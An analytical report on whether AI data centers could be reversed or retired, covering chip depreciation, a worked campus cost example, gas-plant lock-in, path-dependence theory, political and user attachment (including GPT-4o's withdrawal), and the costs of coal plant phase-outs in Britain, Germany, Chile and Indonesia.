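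The evidence on how quickly chips wear out is thin because the industry-wide estimate rests on one unnamed engineer. Obsolescence is a better argument, but it doesn't establish a lifespan either, because an outdated chip can still earn more than it costs to run. The owner may replace it anyway if the site has no spare power and a new chip would do more with the same electricity. How long a chip stays in service therefore depends partly on how scarce computing and power are.

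Cooper defends the longer lives. A useful life is the period for which a particular company expects to use its equipment, so two companies can reasonably choose different lives for the same chip. The choice may also matter less than it seems. If one company sells a $40,000 chip for $20,000 after three years, and another uses an identical chip for six years until it is worthless, each loses about $6,700 a year. Companies that choose an unrealistically long life will eventually have to report a loss. Amazon recorded about $920 million in charges for equipment it decided to retire early.

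Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. He has an interest in that being true, but better software can get more work out of the same machine. Rajgopal responds that a working chip doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough. He wants companies to publish enough information for investors to check each question separately.

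Five to six years seems a reasonable working assumption for the useful life of AI chips, but it is untested. Companies have bought most of their AI chips since 2023, so few are five years old yet. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt data center costs about $13 billion a year if its computing hardware lasts three years, and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Shorter lives would give owners more frequent chances to stop, but would also make AI much more expensive to continue.

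### A $40 billion campus

A campus costing $40 billion, or roughly one gigawatt on the estimates above, shows how these lives combine. Say the owner spends $28 billion on chips that last five years, $10 billion on buildings and equipment that last 20, and $2 billion on grid works that last 40. With straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount each year, the yearly charge is:

**$28 billion ÷ 5 + $10 billion ÷ 20 + $2 billion ÷ 40 = $6.15 billion**

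After one year, $33.85 billion of the original $40 billion, or 85%, is unrecovered. After five years, the chips are fully depreciated, and $9.25 billion, or 23% of the original cost, remains in the buildings, equipment and grid works. If the owner had instead spent $40 billion on coal plants with a 45-year life, 89% would still be unrecovered after five years.

The split in this example is made up, but sourced figures give similar results. The table below uses Epoch AI's figures of $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. It gives the facility a 15-year life and assumes the owner buys no replacement chips.

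| Case | Unrecovered after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $40 billion example, 5-year chips | 85% | 54% | 23% |
| Epoch AI's costs, 3-year hardware | 75% | 25% | 21% |
| Epoch AI's costs, 5-year hardware | 84% | 53% | 21% |
| Epoch AI's costs, 6-year hardware | 87% | 60% | 33% |

If hardware makes up only 58% of the cost, as Bernstein estimates, the five-year figure in the original example rises from 23% to about 32%, because more of the money is in long-lived parts. Under any of these changes, the owner still has a great deal to lose in the first two or three years and much less by the fifth or sixth.

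These percentages are based on book value, which can differ from what the owner could recover by selling. After one year, the chips in the $40 billion example have a book value of $22.4 billion. If the owner closed the site and could sell them for only half that, it would lose $11.2 billion on the chips alone. Resale prices are hard to predict because, as Rajgopal notes, few used AI chips are sold and their prices swing with shortages and gluts. Prices would probably be lowest if the site closed because demand for AI had fallen.

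Company accounts may also show less of the cost as gone in the early years than this part-by-part calculation does. Cooper points out that American accounting rules, unlike international ones, do not require a company to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately. If a company uses a single average life for parts that wear out at different speeds, its early depreciation charges may be too low.

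### Whether new chips offer a way out

AI may give owners a regular chance to pull out that coal never did. Every five years or so, the owner must decide whether to spend another $28 billion. An owner who has doubts can decline, run the old chips until they are no longer worth the electricity, and then give up a site on which most of the original money has been recovered. Coal plant owners have to pay for repairs, but they do not normally have to buy 70% of the plant again every five years.

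The short life of chips also limits what an unsuccessful boom would leave behind. Kshirsagar contrasts chips with the fiber-optic cable that telecom companies laid in the late 1990s. Many of those companies went bankrupt, and others bought their cable cheaply and used it for decades. Cheap three-year-old chips would be much less useful to a new competitor. He regards this as bad for competition, but it helps reversibility, because unused chips would lose their value fairly quickly even if nobody decided to get rid of them.

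However, the existing site makes it cheaper to replace the chips and continue, so owners are less likely to stop than it seems. In Epoch AI's cost model, servers cost their owner about 24% of their price a year, and facilities about 13%. At those rates, $30 billion of hardware costs about $7.2 billion a year, and a $14 billion facility about $1.8 billion. A company building a new site needs enough revenue to cover both, about $9 billion a year, plus running costs. An owner replacing the chips at an existing site has already paid for the facility, so it needs only about $7.2 billion a year plus running costs.

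If demand fell moderately and revenue after running costs dropped from $10 billion to $8 billion a year, companies would therefore stop building new sites but keep replacing the chips in old ones. Owners would stop buying new chips only if revenue after running costs fell below about $7.2 billion a year, and even then they would probably keep the old ones running for a while. In Epoch AI's model, electricity for a one-gigawatt site costs only about $600 million a year, so revenue could fall a long way before it failed to cover the power bill.

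An existing site also saves time. Epoch AI found that developers take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. An owner with a finished building and a working grid connection can install new chips sooner, which is a large advantage when competitors are waiting for power. The grid connection may be the main reason to stay, even though it is a small part of the campus's cost.

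This advantage is weaker if new chips do not fit the old building, and Rajgopal says they may need new buildings, power and cooling. Bernstein expects liquid cooling to become more common as chips use more power in less space, and expects the electrical equipment inside racks to change substantially by 2027 as designs move to higher voltages. An owner who has to replace the cooling and electrical systems along with the chips has less reason to stay at the same site. But the land and grid connection would still be useful, so the owner might well rebuild there.

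The timing of chip purchases is another difficulty. In the $40 billion example, the unrecovered share falls to 23% only because the owner bought all the chips at once. Large sites usually open in stages; Epoch AI forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would open its first phase in March 2026 and its last in September 2027. If an owner replaces a fifth of its chips every year, between 40% and 60% of their total cost is unrecovered at any time. If the buildings and grid works were five years old, the unrecovered share of the whole campus would range from 51% to 65%, so the owner would never have a cheap time to leave.

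The same is true of a company with many sites, especially while it is growing. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, while 李 put their combined depreciation at about $116 billion a year. Their unrecovered investment is therefore growing by roughly $600 billion this year, although not all of that is for AI. If an owner buys a full set of new chips in year five, the unrecovered amount at the $40 billion campus rises from $9.25 billion to $37.25 billion, or 93% of the campus's original cost.

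Chip replacement is best seen as a recurring chance to stop, which someone has to be prepared to take. That chance would be more useful if owners bought chips for a whole building at once and decided well in advance what would make them decline the next purchase. A government that wanted to influence the decision would have to act before the owner orders the chips, because a few months later the owner would again have most of its money at stake.

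### Power plants that outlast the chips

A gas plant that runs for 37 years outlasts seven generations of five-year chips. Operators can stop each time the chips need replacing, but they don't get the same regular opportunities with the plant.

The 16.9 GW of gas plants already under construction to directly supply American data centers would emit 0.8 to 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 over their lifetimes, based on the two emission estimates discussed earlier. That is a small part of the world's committed emissions, but it excludes proposed plants and plants that supply data centers through the grid. Companies are planning gigawatt-scale sites in states such as Texas partly because natural gas is abundant there, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

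*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) cites reports of utilities running existing coal and gas plants harder, postponing their retirement and reopening closed fossil-fuel plants to meet demand from data centers. Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025) also describes a scramble for new power sources that includes restarting closed plants. These individual cases do not show how much fossil-fuel capacity would have closed without AI. Still, keeping an old plant open can take little new money, so it will tend not to show up in totals of AI investment.

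A carbon price would do little to discourage data centers. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt site uses about 7.1 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year and costs $8.5 billion a year. If gas plants supplied all of that electricity, they would emit about 2.5 million tonnes of CO2 a year, at the emission rate Rhoden used for Europe. A carbon price of $100 a tonne would come to around $250 million, or 3% of the site's yearly cost. It could still affect the choice between gas and clean power, because it would be a much larger share of a power company's costs.

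### When clean power supports more fossil power

It might seem that building enough wind and solar farms would keep AI from prolonging the use of fossil fuels. Gui and Dai built a mathematical model to examine when this works. A government first chooses how much renewable capacity to make available to an AI developer. The developer then chooses how capable its AI should be, from 0 to 1, to earn the most profit. Reaching capability *x* takes an amount of electricity equal to

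**k × x^(1+α)**

where *k* sets the overall amount and *α* (zero or more) determines how steeply it rises as AI becomes more capable. If *α* is 1, doubling capability takes four times as much electricity. Fossil fuels can supply whatever renewable power does not.

The result depends on whether the market value of AI rises faster or more slowly than its electricity use. Suppose a developer can build a frontier system that uses 100 units of electricity or a modest one that uses 60. Fossil power costs $1 a unit and renewable power costs 50 cents. The frontier system would bring in $90 and the modest one $32, so value rises faster than electricity use. With fossil power alone, both would lose money, so the developer would build neither. If the government then supplies 60 units of renewable power, the frontier system costs $70 to run and makes a $20 profit, while the modest one makes $2. The developer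 builds the frontier system and buys 40 units of fossil power that it would not otherwise have used.

If the modest system could earn $60 instead, it would make a $30 profit on renewable power alone, so the developer would choose it and use no fossil power. Supplying 100 units of renewable power would also avoid fossil power use, even with the frontier system. The risk arises when a partial supply makes a large project profitable without meeting all of its power needs.

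Gui and Dai add that AI can help people adapt to climate change, for example through better weather forecasts, so it becomes more valuable as climate damage worsens. If its value rises at least as fast as its electricity use, the reasons to keep running the most capable systems on fossil power grow stronger, and emissions continue. They call this the "adaptation trap". If its value rises more slowly, worsening damage can instead justify enough renewable capacity to run AI entirely on clean power, which they call the "adaptation pathway".

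Both outcomes were plausible when the model was tested with figures based on real electricity markets, renewable costs and growth in AI demand. Cheaper renewable power, including when AI itself lowered the cost, could worsen the trap unless it became cheap enough to replace fossil power completely. Competition between developers helped when the potential market was moderate, because lower profits made them more careful about energy costs. In a very profitable market, both competitors kept using fossil power.

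The model gives a good reason to require clean capacity to grow as fast as demand from AI, rather than treating any new wind farm as progress. It depends on strong assumptions, including a government that aims to maximize public welfare and can choose how much renewable power to provide. It also covers only a single period, so it leaves out the aging of plants and equipment. The lock-in it describes lasts only while fossil-powered AI is profitable, so a change in prices could end it at once. In reality, a gas plant built to supply the extra 40 units could outlast the developer's need for them by decades.

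## How users, firms and governments come to protect an installed technology

An owner that keeps a paid-for plant running is protecting its own income. Retiring the plant becomes much harder when people who don't own it, such as customers, suppliers, town councils and legislators, also want it to stay. Their support tends to grow as the technology spreads, partly because many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them.

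### When an early lead decides the outcome

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gave the standard model of this process. Two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the customers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each customer picks the technology with the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it. The payoff is the customer's own liking for the technology plus a bonus for each earlier adopter of it. *Path Dependence*, a reference article on the subject, gives the example of railway track, where a given width is more valuable to a railway when more connecting lines use it.

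Suppose the customers who prefer B like it by 8 units more than A, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 units to a technology's payoff. Those customers will still choose A when:

**A's lead over B > 8 ÷ 0.1 = 80 adopters**

When A is 81 adopters ahead, its lead is worth 8.1 units, slightly more than B's natural appeal. Everyone then chooses A, so the lead keeps growing. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a short restatement of the mathematics, calls this threshold a point of no return.

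If the customers who prefer A like it as strongly as the others like B, each technology has an even chance of winning, and on average about 6,600 people choose before one wins. Doubling the bonus to 0.2 units halves the threshold to 40 adopters and cuts the average wait to about 1,700 people. A government that wants to compare the two technologies before the market settles therefore has much less time when popularity matters a lot to customers. If the customers who favour A prefer it by only 2 units, A still takes the whole market about one time in five, although customers as a group would have been happier with B.

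Correcting the outcome later is expensive. Suppose A leads by 200 adopters, which gives it a bonus of 20 units. A subsidy for B must exceed 12 units per person just to win back the customers who naturally prefer B. The others still choose A, so the lead stays at around 200. To shrink the lead, the subsidy must exceed 28 units, which is enough to win over everyone. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) found that small taxes or subsidies do nothing once a market has locked in, while large ones can drive out the dominant technology.

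AI services have some of these increasing returns. A widely used model gains more compatible tools, more workers who know its quirks and more revenue for developing its successor. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, Silicon Valley had embraced the theory of increasing returns by the 1990s. The theory gives companies a reason to chase an early lead.

Power, by contrast, can get more expensive as use grows. Arthur noted that hydroelectric power costs more as builders use up the best dam sites, and that most ways of generating electricity eventually show diminishing returns. Data centers that compete for the same grid connections also raise one another's costs. Scarce power therefore slows growth that popularity would otherwise speed up, and gives governments more time to decide.

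### Whether markets correct their own mistakes

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis argued that economists had read too much into models like this. An early choice can have lasting effects and do no harm, like a lifelong habit of parting one's hair on the left. It can also turn out badly in a way nobody could have known at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that both are common. They doubt that people often stay with a worse technology when they know a better one would repay the cost of switching, because whoever stood to gain would have a reason to pay for the switch. If B would be better than A once enough people used it, B's owner could sell to the first customers at a loss and recover the money from later ones.

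Liebowitz and Margolis's main example is the home video recorder. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before VHS machines went on sale there in 1977. VHS tapes recorded for longer, which customers wanted, and by mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one. Liebowitz and Margolis cite technical experts who found that Betamax's picture was no better, although other economists had suggested that VHS was the worse technology and won through luck.

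Their argument works best when someone owns the better technology. Arthur's 1983 model assumes that nobody owns it or can manipulate its price, so the history of VHS does not really contradict the model. AI involves both situations. A company whose potential customers use a rival's model can sponsor their switch by offering free credits and help with the move. Going back to clerks has no such sponsor, because no company owns the practice of processing claims by hand, and none could recover the cost of persuading thousands of offices to resume it.

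Climate change raises a different problem. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, points out that the people who would benefit from protecting the climate are spread across the world, while the costs fall on a few fossil-fuel industries that can easily organize. The beneficiaries might gain enough to compensate those industries, but billions of people can't easily arrange a payment. Liebowitz and Margolis respond to such cases by arguing that if arranging the deal costs too much, the better outcome was never really available. Their argument is consistent, but it makes avoidable lock-in rare partly by definition.

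Liebowitz and Margolis's argument fits politics less well than it fits markets. Seto and colleagues contend that lock-in is more frequent and more intense in political institutions, because the people who write the rules intend them to last. Liebowitz and Margolis concede something similar in a footnote, citing the economist Oliver Williamson's point that governments may make a political bargain hard to change so that it stays in force.

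The objection also does little to help someone who made a reasonable choice and now regrets it. A city might adopt AI in 2026 on the best evidence available, want to abandon it in 2036, and have to pay to do so even though nobody made an avoidable mistake. A high cost doesn't make the choice permanent, however. *Unlocking "lock-in" and path dependency* (Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues, 2023) quotes a warning against taking the term "lock-in" too literally. The warning comes from Paul David, the economist who made the typewriter keyboard the theory's most famous example.

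### From a device to a system

Unruh's idea of the techno-institutional complex explains how a technology gains so many defenders. Erickson and colleagues could measure it only crudely, through market share. One of Unruh's main examples is the car. In 1885 the gasoline engine looked like the least promising way to power one because it was noisy, complicated and dangerous. But gasoline was a very cheap by-product of making kerosene, and mass production later lowered the price of the cars.

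The car then became part of a system that included roads, service stations, and rubber and glass suppliers, and each new road made a car more useful. Established companies could also pay for expansion more easily. Unruh cites a finding that American companies funded nearly 90% of their investment between 1952 and 1995 from their own earnings, so investment tended to go to whatever was already successful.

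Organizations grew up around the car. Automotive engineers founded a professional society in 1905, car workers formed a union in 1936, and universities set up departments of highway engineering. Cement companies, brick makers and motoring clubs lobbied for roads. Governments taxed fuel and spent the money on more roads, which brought in more drivers and more tax. Eventually people arranged their homes, jobs and free time around driving, and many resisted limits on it. The United States introduced a speed limit of 55 miles per hour in the 1970s to save oil and abandoned it in 1995.

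Electricity went through a similar cycle. Regulators approved a power plant, the larger system made electricity cheaper, people found new uses for it, and regulators approved another plant to meet the demand. Regulators also have a personal reason to favor established technology, because they could lose their jobs over a blackout. Data centers could easily restart this cycle. If a regulator lets a utility build a gas plant for AI customers who never arrive, the utility has a strong reason to find other customers.

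Organizations differ in how dependent they have become on AI. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, says a tool has become infrastructure when other people organize their work around it, need access to it in order to participate, and cannot replace it without serious disruption. A translator who occasionally asks a chatbot for a synonym is far from that point, but a hospital that uses one model for appointments, staffing and billing may have reached it. Herrera's paper is conceptual and does not measure how many organizations have become this dependent.

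Governments usually support the system rather than any one company. Unruh notes that the US government sued General Motors under antitrust law while continuing to expand the road network. A government could likewise break up a large AI company and still leave the country more dependent on AI than before.

Unruh tells this history as a narrative and doesn't test it formally. He also stresses that a techno-institutional complex can delay replacement but not prevent it. Electric lights replaced gas lamps, and trains replaced canals before trucks replaced trains. But the delays can be long. By 2000, when he was writing, American aviation officials had spent nearly two decades and more than $41 billion trying to modernize air traffic control, and still relied on designs from the 1950s and 1960s.

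### Who would lose from a change of course

Seto and colleagues argue that institutional lock-in is usually deliberate, whereas a technology can become entrenched by accident. Companies that profit from a rule can spend some of that profit defending and extending it, which brings in more money for the next political fight. The resulting rules may work as their supporters intended even if they are bad for society as a whole.

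Colgan, Green and Hale, in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, see climate politics as a fight between two groups of owners. One group's property adds to global warming, as fossil-fuel plants do, while the other's could be damaged by it, as homes and hotels on the coast could be. In a 2020 summary, Colgan describes this as a choice between Miami Beach and ExxonMobil. The conflict becomes "existential" because owners whose assets lose their value also lose the basis of their political power. Green, in *Existential Politics*, observes that owners of the green assets that a low-carbon economy would depend on are fewer than fossil-fuel owners and have relatively little political influence.

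Who supports and who opposes limits on AI infrastructure depends on the policy. A heavy tax on computing would lower the value of almost every data center, but a ban on new ones could raise the value of those already open, because customers would have fewer alternatives. Owners of existing data centers might then side with neighbors who want no more construction. That alliance could stop expansion, but it would break up once someone proposed closing existing sites.

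AI also threatens the value of things other people own, such as a translator's training, a publisher's archive or a house next to gas turbines. Publishers and some unions are well organized, but most of these people have little in common except their losses, and many also use AI.

Governments can deliberately create groups that will defend a policy. The World Resources Institute's *Breaking Carbon Lock-In through Innovation and Decline* describes how Germany first funded solar research and demonstration projects, then offered incentives for installing panels. Each step added manufacturers, installers and customers who defended the policy against later attacks. A government could protect its ability to stop using AI in much the same way. If it paid a company to keep a benefits office's manual process in working order, that company would lobby to keep the contract.

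### Tax exemptions and federal guarantees

Kansas grants qualifying data centers a 20-year exemption from sales tax, long enough to cover four sets of chips that each last five years. At the state's 6.5% rate, the owner of the $40 billion campus described earlier would save about $1.8 billion on a $28 billion set of chips. If the exemption covers replacements, that saving gives the owner a reason to continue each time it decides whether to buy new chips.

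Tax exemptions are a fairly weak form of lock-in. A site that closes stops benefiting, and the state owes it nothing. A loan guarantee gives a government a much stronger reason to keep a site open, because taxpayers must repay the lender if the borrower cannot. Suppose a government has guaranteed a $10 billion loan for a data center, and its environmental regulator considers a rule that would force it to close. The rule could cost the government up to $10 billion, so other officials would have a reason to oppose it even if they had no interest in AI.

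In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal guarantee "that allows the financing to happen", according to Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025). After criticism online, she clarified that industry and government each had a part to play. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, then said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers.

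Brookings compares public funding for AI infrastructure to the Pacific Railway Act of 1862, under which the US government gave railroad companies land and 30-year loans. The companies later charged some farming towns that depended on them as much as the towns could bear, and Congress did not create a federal regulator until 1887. Brookings concludes that any public money for AI infrastructure should come with conditions from the start, mainly open access on fair terms. To keep the infrastructure reversible, a government could also make funding conditional on the owner planning and paying for closure.

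### National security and campaign money

Friar's clarification also appealed to "American strength in technology". Unruh lists national security among the reasons governments give for overriding markets, citing highways, the internet and nuclear power. During the Second World War the US government invested more than $30 billion in the car industry on security grounds. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 likewise presented AI as a race against other countries and called for faster permits for data centers.

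The security argument makes it especially hard for one country to retire AI infrastructure alone. If its government expects rivals to keep theirs, closing its own looks like a loss, even when the sites do some harm at home. But the argument justifies only as much computing as security requires, so a military need for some data centers is no reason to protect every commercial chatbot. A government could keep security needs separate from commercial uses by stating how much capacity it needs and for what.

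AI companies and investors have also spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. That is about 12 cents for every $1,000 that the five largest spenders plan to invest in 2026, so political protection costs little compared with the investment. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger AI safeguards. The two sides disagree mainly about how to regulate a growing industry, and neither is campaigning to shrink it.

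### Habits and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

Users can become attached to a technology without any financial stake in it. Seto and colleagues draw on two explanations of this behavioral lock-in. Psychologists study how repeated choices become automatic, so that a commuter who drives every day stops considering the bus. Sociologists study routines that people share. For example, buildings around the world are increasingly kept close to 22°C, partly to suit computers and other electronic equipment. Shared routines like this are harder for one person to change, because an office worker has little control over the building's cooling system.

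Habits are easier to change when something disrupts them. In one study, drivers given a free one-month bus pass were still taking the bus more often a month after it expired. But when reviewers looked at 77 studies of attempts to change travel habits, they judged fewer than a fifth to be methodologically strong, and only half of the attempts in the strong studies reduced car use.

Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025) argue in *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* that digital technology produces "ratchet effects", meaning that individuals find it hard to give up the technology once a society has organized itself around it. They support degrowth, a movement to reduce production and consumption, and their literature review left out papers that took economic growth for granted. Their paper is therefore more useful for identifying obstacles than for judging their size.

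User resistance delayed OpenAI's retirement of an older model, GPT-4o, by about six months. The company removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users objected, including some who had come to treat GPT-4o as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

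This episode shows that people can become attached to a particular model quickly, since GPT-4o was 15 months old when OpenAI first removed it. It also supports Unruh's view that resistance tends to delay change rather than prevent it. But the users were moving from one AI model to another, which is closer to switching supplier than to giving up AI. Businesses that had built software on GPT-4o kept their access in August, so the episode did not test how much they depended on it. Had they lost it, they might have complained less about the model's personality and more about the cost of rebuilding their systems, especially if their staff could no longer do the work by hand.

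### Few jobs and few local defenders

Coal plants had local defenders that data centers mostly lack. A coal plant provides work for its operators and often for miners and railway crews, sometimes in regions with few other well-paid jobs. Several governments have paid such regions to help them through closures. A data center employs many people during construction but few afterward. To qualify for the Kansas exemption, a company must invest at least $250 million but needs to create only 20 jobs.

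Many communities do not want data centers. In a 2025 poll by Heatmap, an energy news outlet, only 44% of Americans said they would welcome one nearby. Common complaints include noise, water use and higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, found that opponents blocked $18 billion worth of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Some local governments have passed moratoria on new sites, while some states have passed laws protecting a "right to compute".

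The lack of local support should make it easier to stop the expansion of data centers than it was to stop building coal plants. It is weaker evidence that governments could close data centers later. Neighbors have the most to gain from opposing a site before construction, when they can still prevent the noise and the new power lines. Once the data center opens, the local government may come to depend on its property taxes. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, gets a large share of its tax revenue from them. Closing them would put few residents out of work, but the county would have to raise other taxes or cut services.

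Many of a data center's defenders are also far away. They include its lenders and shareholders, the utility that built a substation for it, and customers who may not know where it is. How hard those customers would resist depends on how many sites close. If a company closes one data center and moves the work to another, its customers may not notice, just as households rarely notice when a single coal plant shuts down. If a government closed half of a country's data centers within a year, there would not be enough spare capacity to take over the work, and customers would have a strong reason to fight the closures. Coal customers could get the same electricity from wind farms or gas plants, but AI customers might have to hire and train people to do the work.

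One part of closure would be cheaper because a government would have few data center employees to retrain or compensate. But a plan modeled on coal phase-outs, with most of its money going to plant workers and their towns, would leave out many of the people with the strongest reasons to resist closure.

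## How coal plants have been retired and what it cost

Governments have closed coal plants by taxing their emissions, buying out their owners and ordering public utilities to stop burning coal. The cost to taxpayers has ranged from almost nothing to billions, depending largely on how much the plants could still earn and what contracts protected that income.

| Case | Age of plants | Owners | Main method | Payment to owners | Result |
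|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Mostly 40–50 years | Several private companies | Carbon price, pollution rules and a deadline | None for closing | Last plant closed in September 2024 |
| Germany, hard coal | Mixed, some under 10 years | Many private companies | Auctions, with unpaid closure to follow | €0–155,000 per megawatt in the first three rounds | Seven rounds covering about 10.7 GW |
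| Germany, lignite | Mixed | Mainly two private companies | Negotiated contracts | Up to €4.35 billion | West due to finish by 2030, east by 2038 |
| Chile | From new to over 50 years | Four private companies | Voluntary agreement and a paid reserve | Part of the usual payment for being available | Closures under way, with a 2040 deadline |
| Indonesia, Cirebon-1 | 13 years | A private consortium, mostly foreign | Cheap refinancing for a shorter contract | A $325 million package, never completed | Government dropped the plan in December 2025 |

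### Old plants and a carbon price in Britain

Coal supplied about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012. It has supplied none since September 30, 2024, when the energy company Uniper closed Ratcliffe-on-Soar, a plant dating from the late 1960s.

European pollution rules had already forced owners of old plants to choose between installing expensive filters and closing by the end of 2015 after a limited number of running hours. From 2013 the British government charged power companies a carbon tax on top of the European carbon price, and the tax soon reached £18 a tonne. At the emission rates Rhoden used, that adds about £16 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from hard coal but only £6 to one from gas. Britain had plenty of gas plants, which replaced much of the coal power, and wind farms later replaced more.

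In 2015, when coal was already in steep decline, the British government announced a closing date for coal plants. *The Economics of Coal Phaseouts* (Srivastav and Zaehringer, 2024) cites Britain as a place where carbon pricing substantially reduced coal use, but pollution rules and the age of the plants also contributed. Some owners also received public money for other reasons. For example, Drax, the country's largest coal plant, got subsidies to burn wood instead.

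Britain had few coal miners left to oppose the power plant closures. Most of its pits shut in the decades after the miners' strike of 1984–85, and *Regional Economic Impacts of the Just Energy Transition* (2026) finds that aid often arrived after the jobs had gone, too late to prevent long-term unemployment. Britain's exit from coal power looks inexpensive partly because mining towns had already suffered much of the economic harm from the country's move away from coal.

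### Auctions and negotiations in Germany

Germany still had working mines, and some of its plants were nearly new. Its 2020 coal exit law set a final deadline of 2038 and used different methods for hard coal and lignite.

Owners of hard coal plants could bid in auctions, stating how much they would accept per megawatt to close. The grid regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, chose the cheapest bids and paid each winner what it had asked for. Owners who waited too long risked getting nothing, because from 2027 the government could order closures without compensation.

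The auctions were meant to discourage owners from overstating the cost of closing their plants. In a private negotiation, an owner can say that closing a plant will cost €80 million when the real figure is €40 million, and the government can't easily check. In an auction, an owner who exaggerates may lose to a lower bid and receive no payment.

An auction keeps closure payments low only if enough owners compete. In the first round, 11 bids covering 4,788 megawatts (MW) won, at €6,047 to €150,000 per MW, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020). The agency's *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) reports that the highest winning bid in the next round was €59,000 per MW. But the third round attracted too few bids, so even owners asking for €155,000 per MW won. The average payment was €102,799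 per MW, according to the agency's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). At that average, the owner of a 500 MW plant would receive about €51 million.

Clean Energy Wire reports that the final round also fell short, with owners offering 280 MW of the 542 MW the regulator wanted. They received €45,000 to €85,000 per MW. The law had lowered the maximum price over time, so owners gained little by waiting.

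Some of the money probably went to plants that would have closed anyway. Winners of the first round had only a month to stop operating, which suited owners who had already planned to close. But Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which also won in the first round, had opened only in 2015 and could have run for decades. Vattenfall preferred a payment to years of weak income.

Germany also had to keep its closures from allowing more emissions elsewhere. The European Union limits total emissions by issuing a fixed number of permits, which companies can trade. If a German plant that emits 3 million tonnes a year closes, other companies can buy the 3 million permits it no longer needs. Total emissions over time then stay the same, and taxpayers have paid only to shift them to other companies. The German government said it would cancel a matching number of permits.

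Lignite plants had too few owners for an auction, so the German government negotiated compensation with them. *European Commission approves compensation for early phase out of coal* (RWE, 2023) puts RWE's compensation at €2.6 billion, paid in installments by 2030. LEAG, which runs plants in eastern Germany, can receive up to €1.75 billion. The European Commission approved that payment in November 2025, after investigating it for more than four years.

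LEAG's contract handles uncertainty better than a fixed payment would. Part of the money covers the extra costs of closing early, such as support for workers. The rest covers lost profits, which officials will calculate by formula when each plant closes, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. If high carbon prices have made a plant unprofitable by 2038, its owner shouldn't receive much for profits it would never have earned.

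LEAG owns roughly 7 GW of plants, so its maximum payment is about €250,000 per MW, more than twice the average in the third auction. This doesn't necessarily mean it negotiated a better deal than the auction winners, because lignite plants have very low fuel costs and the payment also covers mines. RWE and LEAG also agreed not to sue over the law, which had some value to the government.

Payments to owners are a small part of the total cost. The law committed €40 billion to four coal regions, about nine times the maximum compensation for the two lignite companies.

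### Chile's paid reserve

In 2019, Chile's government and the four companies that owned its coal plants agreed to close all of them by 2040, beginning with the oldest. The agreement was voluntary, but the government made it more attractive by creating a "strategic reserve". An owner could stop selling electricity from a plant and keep the plant in the reserve for up to five years, ready to restart with 60 days' notice. In return, the owner would keep part of the payment that Chilean power plants receive for being available.

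The reserve reduced the risk for both sides. Chile gets much of its electricity from hydropower, so a drought could leave it short of power. The owner kept receiving some income without having to find customers or buy coal. Srivastav and Zaehringer describe another incentive Chile has used, a loan for building renewable plants in return for scrapping a coal plant.

In 2022 the power company Enel closed Bocamina II, a coal plant in Chile that was only ten years old. Enel was building wind and solar farms in the country and could use them to supply its customers. A company that can make money from the same market in other ways has less reason to defend a coal plant.

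A coal plant in the reserve is more like one that has reduced its output than one that has retired. Keeping it in reserve makes a power cut less likely but also makes the coal phase-out easier to undo.

### The cancelled closure of Cirebon-1

Cirebon-1, a 660 MW plant in West Java, opened in 2012 with a 30-year contract to sell electricity to PLN, Indonesia's state utility. In 2022 the Asian Development Bank chose it for a trial of early retirement. The original plan was a $250–300 million refinancing deal that would close the plant 10 to 15 years early, according to Inquirer Business' *Indonesia, ADB launch first coal power plant retirement deal* (2022). Negotiators later settled on a plan to end the contract in December 2035 instead of July 2042, about six and a half years early, IFR reports.

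The bank wanted the owners to neither gain nor lose. Suppose a plant pays its owners $50 million a year, and they value $1.10 a year from now the same as $1 today. Seventeen more years of income would be worth about $401 million today, and ten more years about $307 million. Closing seven years early would lose them $350 million in future income, but about $94 million now would compensate them. Early Warning System's *Indonesia*, a summary of the bank's plans for Cirebon-1, gives a total project cost of $325 million, including a $125 million loan.

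But PLN and the Indonesian treasury would also have had to pay. The finance ministry estimated that replacing the plant with renewable energy could cost $1.3 billion, largely in subsidies for more expensive electricity. A PLN director said the utility would owe about $3.8 billion in penalties over five years. In December 2025 the government dropped the plan, saying that the plant was still young and relatively clean and that officials would look for an older one to close.

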